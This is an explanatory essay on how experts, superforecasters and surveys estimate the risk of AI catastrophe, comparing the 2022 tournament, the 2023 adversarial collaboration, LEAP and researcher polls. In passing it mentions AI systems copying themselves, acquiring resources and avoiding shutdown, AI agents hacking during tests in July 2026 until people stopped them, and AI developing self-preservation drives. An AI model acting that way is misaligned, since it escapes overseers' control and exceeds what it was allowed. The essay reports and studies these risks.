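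In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applies the problem to forecasts that multiply several uncertain steps. Because each step could be likely or very unlikely, the product varies over orders of magnitude, and a few combinations in which every step is likely pull up the mean. Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argues that we probably live in a world where it is below 3%. But somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention doesn't know which world we live in, so the less likely, more dangerous worlds are part of the risk. In a web forum discussion of this analysis, one participant defended the geometric mean of odds as a sensible default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for simple means.

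A survey's median is the best guide to what a typical expert thinks. The mean is closer to the probability someone should adopt if they trust every respondent equally. Publishing both takes little effort and lets readers see any large gap between them. In the survey of AI researchers, the gap comes from a minority who gave answers far above 5%.

### Who answers

Panels of people who already worry about AI give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers.

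People who think the risk is small rarely make a career of preventing it, so this group would probably give a high figure even if the risk were low. The figure also gives little information about deaths. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, in which people lose control of the future without necessarily dying.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about the risk makes people worry or because worried people choose to learn about it. A one-time survey can't distinguish the two, but surveying people before and after they hear the arguments can show how their concern changes.

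*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience's estimates changed during an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and Kestin then raised counterarguments and took questions. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80% in about an hour.

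That jump exaggerates the change, because the median crossed a boundary between two wide ranges. The estimated mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience kept their first answer. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the newcomers' answers depended on what they had just heard.

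The starting figure of 40–60% reflects who attended more than it reflects the risk. The book's title would have put off many sceptics. Kestin and Soares had also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The middle of their seven options was 40–60%, which may have looked like the normal answer. Anyone who put the risk at one in a million had to choose "under 5%", the same option as someone who put it at 4%.

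Broad surveys can't avoid selection either. Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 working addresses and got answers from 15%. To limit bias, they kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 or an equivalent donation, and they found no sign that non-response had affected the results much. But some people refuse because of their opinion of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. If the mean estimate for extinction among those who didn't answer had been 5%, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 7%, less than half the published 16.2%.

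To avoid suggesting any particular danger, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys which ask for the probability of a catastrophe hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

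Karanam, who did most of the sorting of 3,718 answers by hand, reports the detailed results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk had 3.4%, and a separate category for alignment and control had 4.0%. Together with the categories for advanced AI and human disempowerment, these two total at most 10.4%, since some answers fell into more than one category. Karanam placed one respondent's answer, "Irresponsible deployment of AI to the real-world", under responsibility, which had 3.0%.

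These results are compatible with the higher probabilities. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, and nearly 58% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. The answers about malicious use could cover anything from fraud to an engineered epidemic, and Karanam notes that few people specified which. The London survey is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, but it provides no estimate of how likely AI is to kill a thousand people or a million.

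### A misreported question in LEAP

In its first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed one of its own survey questions. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in December 2030 as the scenario closest to reality. Two outside readers noticed the discrepancy in 2025.

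A forecaster who was sure that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to wrongly judge it rapid. Another forecaster could give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it came and 20% to report it if it didn't. Their answer would be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to two different questions.

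The Institute corrected the report. It had worded the question indirectly so that it could score the forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid but can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to include the indirect question, but also asking a direct one would have shown what the experts themselves believed.

The mistake has little effect on estimates of deaths. With a weight of 23% on the rapid scenario and 77% on the slow one, LEAP's combined estimate is a 1.9% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Raising the rapid scenario's weight to 36% gives 2.4%. The choice of scenarios may be a larger problem. In the original question, even slow progress included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. A forecaster who expected less than that had no scenario to choose, and might well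 put the risk below 1%.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of such estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There are no past cases of human extinction through AI and no accepted theory of it, so a forecaster has only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on that judgement makes speculation look like measurement. Hinton agrees with them at least that everyone is guessing.

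People who organise forecasts acknowledge some of their limits. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. Grace and colleagues say their respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, but defend them as educated guesses by people who know the technology, to be used alongside other evidence such as trends in computing hardware.

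*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. It also argues that forecasts work best as a complement to scenario planning. The accountability argument is strong for questions that will be answered within a few years but weaker for extinction, since a good record on AI benchmarks doesn't prove that someone can judge a disaster that has never happened.

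The objection is therefore weaker for smaller incidents. Forecasters can consult records of past blackouts, plane crashes and cyberattacks, and LEAP's forecast of an event with 50 deaths could prove right or wrong by 2035. The objection is strongest for events that kill a tenth of humanity, where a change of format might alter the answer a hundredfold. Its strength is intermediate for events that kill a million people, for which wars and epidemics are imperfect precedents.

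Critics have also replied that uncertainty can be an argument against restrictions as well as for them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictive policies were likely to increase existential risk, though that forecast is itself uncertain. They proposed that governments prefer measures that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the cost of the measure it is used to evaluate. Suppose a $10 billion measure would halve the chance of an AI incident that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the incident would cost $10 trillion, so the measure is worth funding if the chance is above 0.2%. Most of the disputed estimates are higher than that, so the decision is the same whether the right figure is 3% or 20%. If the measure cost $500 billion, the chance would have to be above 10%, and the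 choice between a mean and a median could decide whether to fund it.

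## Why experts and superforecasters differ, and how accurate they have been

Choosing between estimates such as 3% and 20% would be easier if one group of forecasters had proved more reliable. The largest attempt to compare the groups was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to the end of October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast a range of threats to humanity, explained their reasons in writing, and tried to change one another's minds.

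### The 2022 tournament

Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and settled on their answers. Hadshar's summary, written with the Institute, gives the median answers about AI. The experts in the table are the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
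|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts' estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. If the yearly risk is constant between 2030 and 2050, the forecasts imply a chance by 2040 of about 0.4% for superforecasters and 2.7% for experts.

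Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe of that size by 2100. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. The groups disagreed much more about the size of the risk than about whether it deserved more work.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the person who made it. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on how accurate those predictions were. The method assumes that people who can tell how others will judge the evidence are also good at judging it themselves. If everyone shares a mistake, though, the method rewards people for predicting it.

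Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting together for years, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity more than judgement.

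Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their views on questions where no result was likely to prove them wrong soon. In support, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is evidence of bias on one side, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters handled the arguments any better.

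Part of the gap came from different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave 1%, up from their earlier 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The experts gave 6%, up from 2%. If the groups had disagreed only about whether such AI would exist, their new answers should have matched. Instead, the experts' figure was still six times as high. The comparison is slightly inexact because the later question covered extinction from any cause, not only AI.

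Many of the arguments against a high figure were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Participants wrote that the logistics would be extremely challenging, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but they have almost no bearing on the chance of a million deaths, which an epidemic could cause in a few large cities.

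### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not spent long enough on AI, which was one topic among many. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants argued on a forum and in video calls, where the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views.

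The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Little of even that small movement came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously than they had expected after the release of GPT-4 that spring. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap that remained.

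The groups were closer on a question about deaths. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1%, about eight times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe. Many sceptics said they were concerned about the risks from advanced AI, and one said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

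Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that time would settle by 2030 and that might change people's minds. They rated the best ones by how far the answer could be expected to move a forecast. Suppose a worried participant starts at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 25%, as they must if the participant is consistent:

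0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

By the project's measure, the answer to a question like this is 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a question this informative.

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them. The other group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because several more years would have passed without these abilities appearing.

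The hacking incidents of July 2026 come close to what the sceptics asked for, though the agents were only trying to complete tests and people stopped them. It would be worth asking the same 11 sceptics whether the incidents have changed their forecasts.

Other questions tended to matter to only one side. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Better performance on many ordinary tasks, or larger effects on the economy, would not have changed either group's views much. Each group said it would be strongly influenced by whether its own peers changed their minds.

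The groups agreed about much of the long-term future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. That difference in timing matters far more to a forecast that ends in 2040 than the agreement about the next thousand years.

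Rosenberg and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what had happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

A reader of the Institute's summary suggested that this second habit comes from the position itself, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another reader agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests an argument is weak. That reply would be stronger if those people had a good record of forecasting AI.

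### What had changed by 2026

By 2026 superforecasters had largely lost their caution about AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP's survey of April and May, in which both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

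A few weeks later superforecasters also gave a higher probability than experts to LEAP's smaller event, which had a threshold of 50 deaths. That doesn't mean they had become more worried than experts about the largest catastrophes. The 2023 groups agreed about powerful AI by 2100, but their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160, so agreement about AI progress is poor evidence of agreement about the most extreme outcomes.

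The Forecasting Research Institute's written summary gives the experts' 2026 medians for the loss of a tenth of humanity but no separate figures for superforecasters, so there is no direct evidence that the old gap has closed. The experts' figures seem to have fallen, though. If the rapid scenario is weighted at 23% and the slow one at 77%, LEAP's medians combine to about 3.8% by 2100. That is much closer to the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022 than to the AI experts' 12%. The main reason is probably that LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, while the 2022 figure came from 30 AI specialists. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading threat, and 42% of the experts in the tournament as a whole had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

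The size of the gap also depends on the death toll.

| Outcome caused by AI | Survey | Experts or worried group | Superforecasters or sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 2023 collaboration | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies before 2100 | 2023 collaboration | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 2022 tournament | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Over 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | 2022 tournament | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
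| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 | LEAP, 2026 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |

The 2023 ratios are high partly because the organisers chose people who disagreed. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though, the ratio was smaller for the less extreme outcome. If that pattern continues, experts and superforecasters would differ less about a million deaths than about the loss of a tenth of humanity, and even less about ten thousand deaths. Nobody has asked both groups about either toll, so this is an inference from different panels in different years.

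### How the forecasts turned out

The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. They cover AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

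| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the typical superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030.

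Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate, experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. Their better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields, as well as knowledge.

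Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than members of the public. The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers didn't clearly beat extending the trend, but it was much more accurate than the typical participant, which supports using medians from panels like LEAP, at least for questions about the near future.

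Forecasts made since then have also tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). An OpenAI model had done so by September 2026. If the experts had spread that 60% evenly over the period, they would have given only about 4% to the first year, although the event happening does not in itself make a 60% forecast wrong.

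On average, both the experts and the superforecasters on LEAP's panel have raised their forecasts of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. Of these respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

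The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress than LEAP's median expert, also shortened its timelines during 2026. One milestone it forecasts is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly further. By November, everyone writing the group's next update thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

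Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they should revise immediately. A series of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that the first forecasts were too cautious, although a few related revisions could all have followed from the same surprise.

### Why this record says little about the tail

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The tournament's data therefore don't support trusting the experts' 12% more than the superforecasters' 2.13% on the grounds that experts understood AI better in 2022.

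Because of how forecasts are scored, more questions of this kind wouldn't help much. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so lower scores are better. On an AI benchmark result that did happen, someone who gave it 9.7% scores 0.82 and someone who gave it 24.6% scores 0.57, a difference of 0.25. The two groups' forecasts for the loss of a tenth of humanity by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens, their scores will differ by about 0.00001. It would take about 20,000 such results to outweigh the single benchmark question.

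Waiting until 2040 would hardly help either. Suppose someone in 2022 had thought the experts and the superforecasters equally likely to be right, with the inferred chances of 2.7% and 0.4% for a catastrophe by 2040. If 2040 ends without one, the superforecasters become very slightly more credible:

99.6% ÷ (99.6% + 97.3%) ≈ 50.6%

A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the experts, but it would come too late to be useful.

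Forecasters can still use the accuracy record to correct one part of a forecast, the probability that advanced AI will exist. Superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 more than fourfold when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. If they now think such AI is more likely than they did in 2022, their own reasoning implies a higher risk than they gave then. How much higher depends on what they believe such systems would do, which benchmark scores can't determine.

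### Disagreement among AI experts

AI experts also disagree sharply with one another. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics, and found that their views fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off if it goes wrong, and thought that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, including self-preservation.

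Field tested how well respondents knew four ideas from safety research. About 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, were less likely than the rest to agree that we can always turn an AI off (15% compared with 41%).

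Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of even that correlation may be due to safety researchers, who know the terms from their work.

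In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed. Reading one short text is a weak test of how years of study might change opinions, but the result fits the tournament and the 2023 project, where much longer exposure to the other side's arguments also changed little. Despite their differences, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

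Where people work also seems to matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Among them were seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine in academia. The interviews covered AI that takes over AI research, the starting point of Christiano's argument for loss of control. Twenty of the 25 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. But most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while more academics expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to tell a brilliant research idea from a mediocre one.

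Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen objections to AI progress fail one after another, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss the risks. Some academics said their colleagues would think them cranks for raising the subject, because the field has a long history of broken promises. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and company researchers noted that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join. Working close to the technology could therefore make someone better informed, more biased, or both.

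The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through personal contacts, and they used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" supports the company researchers' view of the early stages of automation, but the academics mainly doubted whether AI could produce original ideas.

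Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would keep their most capable research systems for internal use. Superforecasters and academics would then have to judge systems they had never seen, and the people with the best evidence would be employees with a financial stake in the answer.
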